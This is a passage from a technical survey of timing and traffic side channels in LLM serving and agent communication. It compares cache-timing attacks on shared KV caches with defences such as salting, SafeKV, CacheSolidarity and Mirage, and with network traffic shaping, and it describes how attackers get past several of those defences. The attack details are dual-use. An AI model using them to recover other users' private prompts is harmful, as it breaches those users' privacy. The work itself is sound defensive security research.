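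The attacker used the queue-timing attack described earlier to identify which of four candidate chunks the application had fetched first. The attack was right in 97% of trials on an idle server, 95% at a quarter of capacity and 85% at half, compared with 25% for guessing. In this experiment only, the attacker knew when the victim asked the question. Without that knowledge, a hit would show only that somebody had used the chunk recently.

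Choosing among four candidates is much easier than searching the whole collection. Sun and Xiao estimate that 1.9% to 2.8% of tests on a wrong candidate were positive, partly because earlier tests had put that text in the cache. At that rate, an attacker who tested all 429 chunks would get about 8 to 12 false positives along with the right answer.

To test the second chunk, the attacker would have to know the application's template and get the first chunk right. In principle, the attacker could continue this way and learn the order of the retrieved text, but Sun and Xiao tested only the first chunk. In their test, the attacker learned what one step of the pipeline retrieved, but already knew that the pipeline had that step.

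### Which agents contact each other

When agents belong to different organisations, their messages cross the public internet, and the addresses show who is contacting whom. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, calls the record of these messages the communication graph. It contains each message's sender, receiver, time, size and direction. If a company's agent contacts a sanctions-screening agent, then a payment agent, then a contract-review agent, an observer might guess from the names alone that it is preparing an international deal.

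Dangol built a collection of 270 workflows using A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different vendors delegate tasks to each other. The agents were official examples that called OpenAI and Gemini models. The collection covered nine types of workflow, each with three versions that combined the agents differently.

A classifier given only the communication graph, without descriptions of what each agent does, identified a workflow's type 67% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It reached 37% accuracy from the first three tenths of a workflow and the full 67% from the first four tenths. Combining each streamed answer into a single observation reduced the average workflow from 376 messages to 11, but accuracy hardly changed. The classifier therefore relied on the sequence of agents and the size of their answers, not on the fine detail of streaming.

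The addresses added little in this collection because a coordinating agent stood in front of the others. They mattered more in a test with six types of artificial workflow, where Dangol gave the classifier one kind of information at a time. With six types, guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Addresses | 100% |
| Gaps between messages | 84% |
| Amount of data | 68% |
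| Order and number of messages | 45% |

Recognising a workflow early could let an observer act before it finishes, for instance by taking a scarce item that an agent is about to buy. Dangol measures this advantage with a capture ratio. Suppose a share p of all workflows are worth interfering with, and the observer may pick that same share. If a fraction q of the picks are right, the ratio is

(q − p)/(1 − p).

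The ratio is 0 for random picks and 1 for perfect ones. If 30 of the 270 workflows are valuable, p is 0.11. The measured ratio of 0.63 then means about 20 of the observer's 30 picks would be right, compared with about three by chance. When the observer saw only the first fifth of each workflow, the ratio was 0.41, or about 14 right picks.

Dangol also ran a live version in which an observer raced an agent for a limited resource. The observer won essentially every valuable round, while choosing at random would have won half. The agents and the resource were part of the experiment, so the result shows that an observer can be fast enough, but not that anyone could do the same to a deployed system.

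Dangol applied the same method to records of microservices, the small programs that make up many large websites, and identified their type 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the agents. This suggests that agent traffic isn't unusually revealing. But agents may communicate across several companies' networks, whereas microservices usually communicate within one. In a public registry of MCP servers, which give agents access to tools, Dangol found 1,424 reachable addresses. Cloudflare hosted or relayed traffic for 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together for 75%. Each company can see the connections to the servers it hosts or relays traffic for, though not everything else that the agents do.

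### Known and unknown workflows

In Dangol's most important test, the classifier trained on two versions of each of the nine workflow types and had to recognise the third, which it had never seen. Accuracy fell from 67% to 18%, close to the 11% expected from guessing, and for seven of the nine types it recognised none of the new versions. The classifier had learned which type each of the 27 workflows belonged to, but not what all workflows of one type, such as purchasing, have in common.

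Pouryousef and colleagues' results look better because their classifier could recognise new tasks, but those tasks came from the same ten categories and ran on the same system. When they changed the coordination, which is closer to Dangol's test, accuracy was still 52%. The agents' roles and model stayed the same, which may explain why more of the fingerprint remained. Both results suggest that an eavesdropper can recognise a company's routine workflows after collecting labelled examples of them, but will do much worse with a new workflow.

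To reconstruct an unknown workflow, an observer has to divide the traffic into steps, work out what each step does, and decide which steps depend on which others. Li and colleagues tested the second of these tasks. They sorted the steps of agent runs into 47 groups, such as searching, writing code or fetching a page, and trained eight classifiers to recognise a step's group from its traffic.

The classifiers were right 36% to 46% of the time. Always answering "search" would have been right 25% of the time. The ten most common groups made up 72% of the steps but more than 91% of the correct answers, so the classifiers missed most of the less common steps. If mistakes were independent, a classifier with 46% accuracy would get every step of a six-step run right only about 1% of the time. An observer who knew which steps usually follow each other could do better. But an eavesdropper would also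 have to find the start of each step in the traffic, which Li and colleagues took from the agents' logs.

Recognising the general purpose of a whole run was easier. The best of 13 methods sorted runs into five scenarios with 73% accuracy. Most confusion was between answering general questions and assessing scientific evidence, which both consist of searching, reasoning and writing an answer. Eight of the methods did better on average when given only the model calls, without the traffic to websites and tools.

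An observer might reconstruct the branches without any training by tracking how the conversation grows. Suppose an agent uploads 40 kilobytes and receives 2. A later upload of 45 kilobytes could be the same conversation with 3 kilobytes of tool results added. A small upload that fits no earlier conversation could be a new subagent. Nixon and colleagues used the same idea to link requests in the Chutes log, where they had exact token counts. The method would fail if the provider stored the conversation, the agent shortened its history, or several branches had similar sizes. No one appears to have tested it on encrypted traffic.

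Someone with a complete diagram of the calls would still be uncertain of their purpose. Li and colleagues included runs in which agents attacked websites or wrote malicious code. Four of the 13 methods detected nearly all the website attacks, which involve distinctive scanning. The same four detected none of the runs that produced malicious code, because the traffic looked much like that of ordinary programming. Some other methods did fairly well on both, and they may have picked up the repeated attempts and changes of approach when an agent tried to get around a security check.

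## Defences in the cache and the scheduler

A provider can protect cached text by limiting who shares it, delaying responses, or restricting accounts that seem to be testing guesses. Many designs combine these methods. They protect the text of prompts, but customers can still measure the level of demand from queues and output speed.

### A separate cache for each tenant

Salting gives each tenant a private part of the cache. A secret value in the first block's key changes every later key, so someone who sends the same text without that value gets a cache miss. Pennas and colleagues note that vLLM introduced this option after a security vulnerability in its shared cache was disclosed.

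*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) describes KVGov, a set of defences built around salting. KVGov computes each salt from the account's identity and a secret on the server, which takes about 1.3 microseconds per request. In simulations, salting cut the success of three published attacks from 100% to 0%. Addagada treats both figures as checks on the simulation, because they follow directly from its assumptions. Salting protects an account because an outsider can't calculate that account's salt, but it requires every layer of the cache to use the salt, which the shared store described earlier did not.

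Separate caches prevent reuse between tenants, and the amount of reuse lost varies greatly. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports reuse rates between users of 9% in a collection of multi-turn chats, 25% in public chatbot conversations and 63% in a collection of task prompts. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter one. In the business traffic described earlier, hits between users were rare, so salting would reduce reuse only slightly for such a service.

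Giving each user a separate cache can add much more delay when a service is near capacity. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested 64 users who all sent the same prefix. At 8 requests per second, separate caches increased the time to first token only from 86 to 88 milliseconds. At 16 requests per second, they increased it from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds, because the GPU had to process the same prefix again for each user and a queue built up.

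Salting by account doesn't separate people who share an account, such as a reseller's clients or the users of an application. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust each other. The provider can't see those groups, so the reseller or application has to pass on a key for each group. Every further division reduces reuse. If a hundred employees use the same coding agent under one salt, the first employee's request fills the cache for everyone, but separate salts would make each employee fill their own.

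### Sharing only text that seems harmless

Addagada suggests applying the salt only where prompts begin to differ. Suppose an application puts 2,000 tokens of standing instructions in front of 119 tokens of private text. All tenants could share the instructions, and the engine would process 8 blocks of a new prompt instead of 133. Addagada estimates that the first token would then take 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 149.6 if nothing was cached and 32.8 if everything was. This would keep

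(149.6 − 41.2)/(149.6 − 32.8) ≈ 93%

of the time that full sharing saves. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, the figure falls to 63%. These are extrapolations, and vLLM's salt option currently covers the whole prompt.

A cache hit on an application's shared instructions shows that the application is in use, but not which user sent them. Addagada argues that the instructions reveal nothing, since every user of the application sends them, but this is true only if the attacker is trying to identify the user.

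SafeKV, the system built by Chu and colleagues, tries to find the private parts of prompts automatically. Every new cache block starts out private to the account that created it. The system then checks the block in the background and makes it shareable only if it finds nothing sensitive:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers.
2. A small language model with 1 billion parameters looks for less obvious private information.
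3. If the small model is unsure, the service's main model checks the text again along with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

A private block becomes shareable only if every check that applies to it fails. Suppose the rules miss 60% of private blocks, the small model misses 5% of those, and the main model misses half of the blocks that are left. Then 1.5% of private blocks (0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5) become shareable.

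Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV kept the attacker from reliably telling cache hits from misses on sensitive text in an average of more than 94% of test periods. Compared with separate caches, it reduced the delay added to the first token by up to 41% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where the context mattered. The main model can correct these mistakes only when the small model's confidence is low.

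Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description and found that it protected 97% of the prompts that contained secrets. It missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". When the checking model ran on the same GPU as the main one, its checks took 2.6 seconds on average, and other users couldn't reuse the text in the meantime.

SafeKV is designed to share text that contains no personal information, including standing instructions and tool definitions, so an attacker can still test for these to learn which applications are active. Shared documents pose a similar problem, because the choice of document can reveal something about a private question even if the document is public.

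### Restricting text after suspicious use

CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, tracks who reuses cached text, regardless of what the text means. Suppose Ana sends an application's instructions followed by her own details. The system records Ana as the owner of each new block. Ben then sends the same instructions with different details. He can reuse the instructions, but the system flags the last block he shares with Ana. When Carla sends a third version, she can reuse the text up to the flag, but nothing that Ana or Ben wrote after it. Ana and Ben can still reuse their own text.

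CacheSolidarity added 0.007 milliseconds per request, and its performance stayed on average within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. Compared with separate caches, it increased cache reuse by up to 70% and reduced latency by up to 30%.

Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in CacheSolidarity. It can't protect the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses the secret on the first try, before anyone else has triggered a flag. In four public collections of prompts, at most 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed the secret on its first try in 1.5% to 5% of prompts. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected 96% of the prompts with secrets.

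Those figures matter less to an attacker who already suspects what someone sent. Such an attacker needs only the first try to test that suspicion, and in Sun and Xiao's experiments this test had an advantage of about 0.98 against CacheSolidarity. The flags also created a new leak. A flag's position depends on where another user's prompt differed from the owner's, and it determines how much of a later prompt comes from the cache. By measuring that amount, Sun and Xiao could tell what the other user had sent, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

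CacheSolidarity can switch off its protection when cache hits and misses take similar times, for example under heavy load. Pennas and colleagues found that attacks stopped succeeding once they kept the protection on until the distributions of hit and miss times overlapped by about 60%. But that overlap reflects only the delay of the request that hits the cache. On Sun and Xiao's busy server, that delay revealed little about a 1,024-token text, while the delays of requests queued behind that request revealed nearly everything. The system could therefore switch off its protection while an attack still works. Sun and Xiao couldn't test this because the published code lacks the switch, so they left the protection on throughout.

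SafeKV also monitors shared blocks for suspicious reuse and can make them private again. It divides the number of different users who hit a block by the number of hits, so twenty hits from two users give a ratio of 0.1, and twenty hits from twenty users give 1. Chu and colleagues define suspicious reuse inconsistently. The design section describes a sudden high ratio on a block that previously had one user, but the security analysis describes a ratio that stays low. Under either definition, an attacker who needs only one test gets the answer before the system reacts.

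KVGov adds audits and distributes them according to how much an attacker would gain from each tenant. Suppose two tenants are worth 1 and 0.5 to an attacker, and the provider can audit one tenant at a time. If it audits the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, the attacker expects to gain 1/3 from either. Auditing each tenant half the time would leave an expected gain of 0.5 from the first. In a simulation with very unequal tenants, this method reduced the attacker's expected gain by 12.6% compared with random audits. An audit may help identify an attacker, but it doesn't hide the cached text.

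A provider could also look for the burst of short requests that Sun and Xiao's attack needs. If the provider enforces its per-minute limits every second, a single account would need a limit of about 3,000 requests per minute to send the 51 requests for a 1,024-token text in one burst. But the attacker can spread the burst over several accounts, or make it look like a batch job that classifies long documents and returns one token for each. Blocking such bursts would also block customers who run those jobs.

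### Delaying responses

Several attack papers suggest delaying cache hits so that they look like misses. Gu and colleagues noted that the provider would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version, in which the hit itself looks exactly like a miss. But the requests behind it still moved forward in the queue, and the attacker's advantage was 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

Random delays can affect every response, including those queued behind a hit. When KVGov's simulation added random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the PromptPeek attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 1%. But the simulation used assumed times of 5 milliseconds for a hit and 50 for a miss. The same delays had no effect on the simulated InputSnatch attack, apparently because that attacker could see directly whether a text was cached.

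Sun and Xiao's attack can stretch the difference to a whole engine step, or 156 milliseconds on their server. The attacker compares a request sent after the tested text with one sent before it. Each response has its own random delay, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 20 ≈ 28 milliseconds. If s is the shift, σ is the standard deviation of each delay and the engine's own timing variation is negligible, the attacker's advantage is at least

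2Φ(s/(2√2 σ)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With s = 156 and σ = 20, the value in brackets is about 2.76, and

2Φ(2.76) − 1 ≈ 2 × 0.997 − 1 = 0.994.

More requests help the attacker average out the noise. With k requests on each side, the value in brackets is √k times as large. For a shift of 10 milliseconds, one request on each side would guarantee an advantage of 0.14, and sixteen would guarantee 0.52.

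To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add random delays that averaged 9 to 16 times the shift. These delays added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, more than the roughly 0.07 seconds that a cache hit on 1,024 tokens saves.

The table shows the advantage that remained in their tests of different defences.

| Defence | Conditions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Hits look exactly like misses | Idle server | 0.96–0.99 |
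| Random 20 ms delays | Idle server, text of 1,024 tokens or more | About 0.99 |
| Random 20 ms delays | Up to half of capacity | 0.99–1.00 |
| At least 5 ms between requests | Busy server, 1,024-token text | 0.56–0.66 |
| At least 20 ms between requests | Busy server, 4,096-token text | 0.69–0.84 |
| CacheSolidarity | First hit by another account | About 0.98 |

Under load, the noise reduced the advantage of the original attack, which grouped responses by the gaps between them, to between 0.41 and 0.95. But the attacker could recover by measuring how long each engine step took and using those times to assign responses to steps. Spacing requests out worked better because other users' requests could interrupt the test. It gave no protection on an idle server, where the attack still had an advantage of 1.00 with up to 30 milliseconds between requests.

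Another proposal is to release responses only at fixed times. Suppose the service sends answers every 100 milliseconds. A response ready at 199 milliseconds goes out at 200, while one ready at 201 waits until 300. An attacker who can time a request so that its response is ready close to a release time can turn a tiny shift in timing into a 100-millisecond difference.

### Mirage: delays only under attack

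Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays responses only after an account has tried several guesses. The operator first decides which prompts are sensitive, either by scanning their text or by treating a whole application as sensitive. Mirage then works as follows:

1. It counts how many different continuations a user sends after a sensitive prefix. Each new one adds 1 to a score, which falls by 0.5% a second. Repeating the same prompt adds nothing.
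2. While the score is 1 or less, responses go out normally. A second guess soon after the first raises the score to about 2 and triggers a lockdown. Without further guesses, the score takes about 138 seconds to fall back to 1.
3. During a lockdown, the gateway estimates how long a slow cache miss of the same length would take. It uses the 97th percentile of recent misses and adds a margin of 20%. It holds back any answer that is ready earlier.
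4. It delays every token of the answer by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the others would pile up behind it and arrive in a revealing burst.
5. If several answers under the same locked prefix finish together, it releases them in random order.

In one test, the first token for a normal user's cached prompt arrived after 150 milliseconds. During an attack, it took 418 milliseconds because Mirage added a delay of about 268 milliseconds. This delay would not change the time between tokens.

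Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against Early Bird, InputSnatch and OptiLeak, an attack that uses the order in which answers return. The table shows success rates for recovering private text.

| Attack | 14B model, no defence | 14B model, Mirage | 8B model, no defence | 8B model, Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | 92.4% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| InputSnatch | 59.4% | 0.4% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| OptiLeak | 68.8% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |

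Mirage protected the text about as well as separate caches did, but slowed the system much less. The delay for public prompts was within 1.5% of the delay with no defence. In the test with 64 users and 16 requests per second, the time to first token was 611 milliseconds with Mirage and 1,858 with separate caches. At high load, an 8-billion-parameter model handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches.

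The counting rule does not reliably distinguish one attacker from many honest users. When all users shared one score, ordinary questions about the same sensitive document triggered the lockdown, and Mirage delayed 93% of them, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Giving each user a separate score solved this in a simulation, but an attacker with ten verified accounts would then get ten guesses without delay, one for each account's score.

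A patient attacker could also wait between guesses. In a test that reset the score before each guess and kept the victim's text in the cache, the attacker succeeded 76.5% of the time. Yan and Zhang call this an unrealistic upper bound, because a busy service would probably drop the text during the long waits. That argument is weaker for services that keep cached text for 12 or 24 hours. Operators can prevent this attack by delaying even the first guess, but then honest users also lose the faster responses that caching provides.

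### Any benefit is also a signal

Mirage stays fast because the GPU moves on to other requests while the gateway holds an answer back. Sun and Xiao's attack detects the time this saves. They prove more generally that if a tenant benefits from text that others have cached, that benefit reveals something about what the others sent.

Suppose Dana, who has an ordinary account, sends a text that other accounts have already sent. Compare this with a second case, in which those accounts had sent different text of the same length. If no ordinary account can tell the two cases apart, Dana's can't either. Her answers must then follow the same pattern of delays in both cases, so on average they come no faster when others have already sent her text. The proof holds however the provider schedules requests or uses account identities.

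If the defence leaks a little, tenants can gain a little. Let ε be the largest advantage an attacker can have in a single test, k the number of other accounts that sent the text, and R the largest possible difference in delay. The average gain is at most

R × k × ε.

With R = 2 seconds, k = 5 and ε = 0.01, Dana's average gain can't exceed 0.1 seconds. With k = 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 20 seconds, but the gain can't exceed 2 seconds anyway, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large benefit from very popular text. But ε limits only what an attacker can learn about one account's use, so the combined effect of a thousand accounts could still reveal that a popular application runs on the service.

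The theorem covers accounts within the provider's rate limits. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give larger customers a benefit that everyone else can't detect.

Another proposed design leaks nothing in theory. The provider also runs a copy of the scheduler that does no model computation. The copy treats every cache hit on another tenant's text as a miss and calculates when each step would end. The real engine skips the cached work, then waits until that time before starting the next step. If a step would take 156 milliseconds without the other tenant's text and takes 90 with it, the GPU is idle for 66 milliseconds. The engine sends every answer at the time the copy calculates, including answers to requests queued behind the hit.

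The two schedulers run in lockstep, so customers see exactly what they would with separate caches. Only the provider benefits, by saving energy or using the idle time for work that never delays a customer. Sun and Xiao have proved this for one instance. The proof requires exact timers and outputs that don't depend on which requests share a batch, which vLLM doesn't yet guarantee.

A pause that hides a cache hit is hard to time because the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. It has to add a little extra time to every step that might contain a hit, even if none occurs. Sun and Xiao estimate that these pauses would use up the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how precisely the provider can predict step times.

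They also tested fixed step times by running the model's main calculations on a GPU. The GPU ran faster after idling, which revealed cache hits. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no safety margin and 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin removed the signal in one run, but in a repeat with slightly different calibration, the advantage was between 0.19 and 0.57 for margins of 3%, 5% and 7%.

### What Mirage's proof covers

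Yan and Zhang call Mirage a provable defence, which is consistent with Sun and Xiao's results because the two papers make claims about different observations. Mirage's proof covers the timing an attacker sees in the answer to a guess, including when the first token arrives and the length of the gaps between later tokens. It doesn't cover the timing of unrelated requests queued behind that guess.

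The proof also rests on three assumptions:

- The system has recognised the prefix as sensitive, assigned all the guesses to it, and started the lockdown.
- Once the attacker knows when the first token arrived, the later gaps reveal nothing more about whether the text was cached.
- The first-token times of delayed hits and misses differ by at most a small amount, which the paper calls δ.

Under these assumptions, the attacker's advantage from one guess is at most δ. Yan and Zhang estimate δ from how well a classifier can distinguish delayed hits from misses. An AUC of 0.53 gives an estimate of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06, so an attacker would need at least 17 guesses to learn one bit. Other tests gave AUCs of up to 0.63, which would raise the estimate to 0.26, or about four guesses per bit. Some of the measured difference may be noise, because Yan and Zhang counted any AUC below 0.5 as the same distance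 above it. A better classifier could also find a larger difference, so these estimates aren't upper limits on δ.

Mirage does account for other requests in one case, when an attacker sends several guesses under the same locked prefix. The random release order is meant to hide which guess matched. In a test with up to 16 requests running at once, the attack on return order failed for all 120 targets, but the proof doesn't cover this part of the defence.

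Sun and Xiao's attacker surrounds the guess with requests made of fresh text, which is outside the locked prefix. Mirage doesn't change the engine's scheduling, so a cache hit should still move those requests forward. If the gateway treats them as public, it releases them without delay, and their timing should reveal the hit even if the guess itself looks exactly like a miss. The attack also needs only one guess, which Mirage's default settings allow through before any lockdown.

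The attack might be harder if the operator treated an entire application as sensitive, because Mirage could then count the surrounding requests as new guesses and delay them too. That might remove some of the shift, but requests that had already waited longer than Mirage's target would go out without further delay. Neither paper tested the other's system. In their SGLang experiments, Yan and Zhang scheduled the longest cached match first, whereas Sun and Xiao scheduled requests in order of arrival.

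## Traffic shaping on the network

Defences in the cache and scheduler do little against an eavesdropper on the network, who records the size, timing and direction of encrypted messages. Traffic shaping changes these features so that they depend less on what the user or agent is doing. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) sorts such defences by what they change. Padding changes sizes, delays change timing, and dummy packets can change the pattern of uploads and downloads. A defence that changes only one of these features leaves the others exposed.

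### Padding messages and grouping tokens

Padding adds meaningless data to a message. If every message is padded to the same size, an observer learns nothing from the size but can still count the messages and time the gaps between them.

Random padding usually needs less data but hides less. Suppose a service adds 0 to 32 random bytes to each one-token message. A single message reveals little about the length of its token. Over 400 messages, however, the average padding varies by only about half a byte, so an observer who knows the range can work out the average token length to within about one character. The total length of the answer also remains visible.

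Grouping puts several tokens into one message, which hides the lengths of the individual tokens and most of the time gaps between them. An observer can still see the approximate length of the answer and the average generation speed. Grouping also saves bandwidth. If each message has 100 bytes of overhead and each token has 4 bytes, five separate messages take 520 bytes and one group of five takes 120. However, grouping adds delay, because at 50 tokens per second the first token in each group of five waits 80 milliseconds for the other four.

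### Whisper Leak's tests of three defences

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, grouping and dummy packets against Whisper Leak, their attack that picks out conversations about money laundering. For padding, they recorded traffic from Microsoft's live service with the padding switched on and off. They simulated the other two defences by altering recorded traffic. The table shows the attack's average precision on GPT-4o-mini, a model on which the defences worked unusually badly.

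| Defence | Provider | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Even small reductions like these may matter a great deal when the topic is rare. In the original tests without defences, the attack scored 98.6% on OpenAI's version of GPT-4o-mini and 93.4% on Microsoft's. If there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an attacker who found half of the targets would have a projected precision of 100% on OpenAI's version and 0.4% on Microsoft's. If padded traffic behaves similarly, a fall of five points could make a broad search impractical. McDonald and Bar Or judge that padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though they didn't publish projections for padded traffic.

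Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, which McDonald and Bar Or couldn't explain. Results were also mixed for services that already grouped tokens. The attack scored 99.1% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent 6, and 83.5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent 55. It scored only 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent one token at a time, so group size isn't the only factor.

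The dummy packets had realistic sizes and went out at random intervals, about twice as often as real ones. They didn't delay the answer, but they increased traffic to two or three times its normal volume. Their effect on the attack varied widely between models. When the attacker used only packet sizes, average precision fell from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 mini but didn't fall on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

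A defence can appear to work only because the attacker's classifier wasn't trained on traffic that uses it. McDonald and Bar Or appear to have avoided this problem by training a new classifier for each defence, although they don't say so explicitly. An attacker could also collect more data than they did. In an experiment with 121,111 recorded conversations, average precision on undefended traffic from Microsoft's GPT-4o kept rising as the training set grew.

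### What providers have deployed

Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues showed that token lengths could reveal the text of answers. The padding is a string of random length, sent in an extra field with each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or told providers about the Whisper Leak attack in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft then adopted similar padding.

| Provider | Date of fix |
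|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 |
| xAI | August 2025 |
| Mistral | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 |

Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November 2025. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already grouped tokens, probably to send fewer network messages or update the screen less often rather than to protect privacy.

Padding and grouping don't stop attacks that are tailored to one application. The NetEcho attack by Zhang and colleagues was tested against applications that used these defences, and it recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompts. The deployed padding also covers only the streamed answers. In Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment with teams of agents, the most useful feature was the size of the agents' uploads, which padding the answers wouldn't change.

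### Constant-rate sending and differential privacy

Constant-rate sending hides the size, timing and number of messages. The sender transmits packets of one size at fixed intervals, fills empty slots with dummy data, and delays real data when there is too much to send at that rate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) calls this independent link padding, because the traffic does not depend on what the user does.

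Shaped traffic has to continue while the user is idle, or its start and end will show when the user was active. Someone who receives streamed answers for five minutes in an hour would need a full hour of traffic, 12 times as much. Stochastic traffic padding, a variant that needs less traffic, adds dummy periods that look like real activity. If dummy traffic filled a fifth of the 55 idle minutes, the hour would have 16 active minutes, or 3.2 times the original traffic. The observer would know that about 31% of the visible activity was real (5 of 16 minutes), but not which part.

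Differential privacy offers a compromise with a measurable guarantee. A differentially private shaper might check every 100 milliseconds how much data is waiting, add random noise to that amount, and send that much data. If the noisy amount is larger than the real one, the shaper fills the gap with dummy data, and if it is smaller, some real data waits for the next interval.

A parameter called ε limits how much the observer can learn. For any two streams of data that the system promises to make hard to distinguish, no pattern of traffic may be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. An observer's advantage is then at most

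(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The limit is 0.05 with ε = 0.1 and 0.46 with ε = 1. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. With Laplace noise, a common choice, the average size of the noise is the difference to be hidden divided by ε. Hiding a 12-kilobyte difference in one interval would take an average of 12 kilobytes of noise with ε = 1 and 120 kilobytes with ε = 0.1.

The guarantee weakens with each interval the observer sees. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 50 intervals at 0.1 total 5 and give a limit of 0.99, which is almost no protection. More careful accounting gives a somewhat lower limit. An agent that works for an hour would need far more noise per interval than a single chat answer to get the same overall guarantee.

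*NetShaper* (2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, describes a general system of this kind. It sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel that can run on a separate machine, so it can protect several applications at once. The researchers tested it on video streaming and web services. They report that it defeated two traffic classifiers, one of their own design, with modest overheads. McDonald and Bar Or mention NetShaper as an option for language models but didn't test it, and there seems to be no published test on AI traffic.

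### Prompt rewriting and attackers who retrain

Users can alter their traffic without the provider's help by changing their prompts. As described earlier, Pouryousef and colleagues lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5% by adding instructions around each prompt. Changing the temperature helped less, and a temperature of 0.5 had a smaller effect than either 0.3 or 1.5.

The attacker's classifier had not been trained on traffic with the added instructions. An attacker who knew about them could collect new training data and might regain much of the lost accuracy. The result therefore shows protection only against a classifier that has not been retrained. The extra instructions also use tokens in every request and may change the answer.

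Research on other kinds of traffic gives reason for caution. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) explains that adaptive padding, which inserts dummy packets where they should be most confusing, made attacks on the Tor anonymity network less successful. Newer deep-learning attacks could still find useful patterns in the padded traffic. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of smart devices, therefore tests each defence against an attacker trained on traffic with that defence, then repeats the test with fresh traffic and with increasing exposure. Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark would allow a similar test of prompt rewriting.

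### Hiding an agent's calls

An agent's traffic is harder to shape than a single chat's because the number of calls and the pauses between them also reveal information. Suppose an agent makes four model calls with uploads of 3, 9, 4 and 12 kilobytes. Padding each upload to 12 kilobytes increases the total by 71%, from 28 to 48 kilobytes. An observer can no longer tell the calls apart by size, but can still count them and measure the pauses between them.

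Dummy calls or a fixed schedule can hide more. The table compares some options for the same task.

| Method | Data uploaded | What an observer can still see |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 28 KB | Four calls, their sizes and the pauses |
| Padding to the next power of two | 40 KB | Four calls, two small and two large, and the pauses |
| Padding to 12 KB | 48 KB | Four calls and the pauses |
| Padding to 12 KB, with dummies up to eight calls | 96 KB | Eight calls and the pauses |
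| 12 KB every 10 seconds for two minutes | 144 KB | That a task of up to two minutes ran |

The fixed schedule also delays the agent. A call that becomes ready at a random moment waits five seconds on average for the next slot, so four calls in sequence would stretch a 100-second task to two minutes. Tasks that finish early must keep sending dummy data, and a task that needs more than two minutes has to run for a second full period or reveal that it was longer. Downloads need the same treatment, because the size of each answer would otherwise help an observer identify the step.

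Longer tasks need more bytes of padding, because the conversation grows with every call. If an agent makes 40 calls and its uploads grow evenly from 10 to 300 kilobytes, they total 6.2 megabytes. Padding every upload to 300 kilobytes would raise the total to 12 megabytes.

Dummy calls are cheap only if the provider cooperates. The client and the provider could agree on a hidden marker that lets the provider discard dummy messages without running the model. Without such an agreement, the model has to process every dummy upload as a real request, and the customer has to pay for it.

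With padding alone, an observer could probably still learn a good deal from the traffic. The classifier that Pouryousef and colleagues trained on agent teams recognised the type of task more than half the time even without packet and burst sizes. Real padding would also change some of the remaining features, for instance by splitting messages into more packets, so its effect could differ somewhat.

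### What stronger protection costs

Dangol measured several of these defences on traffic between agents. An observer of this traffic also sees which agent contacts which, so the tests included fresh identifiers, which stop the observer from recognising an agent by a permanent address.

On the collection of real agent traffic described earlier, fresh identifiers alone left accuracy at about 67%, because the addresses had revealed little. Padding all messages to a constant size and sending them at a fixed pace reduced accuracy to about 47%. Both defences together reduced it to chance.

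This result depends on how much detail the observer records. The measurements treated each streamed answer as a single observation, which hides the number of messages in it. In a more detailed test, Dangol measured message sizes and times on a live connection for six types of artificial workflow. Guessing would identify the type correctly 17% of the time.

| Connection | Accuracy with permanent addresses | Accuracy with fresh identifiers | Time per workflow |
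|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTTPS | 99% | 92% | 0.26 s |
| Tor | 98% | 65% | 5.89 s |
| Nym | 97% | 73% | 8.26 s |
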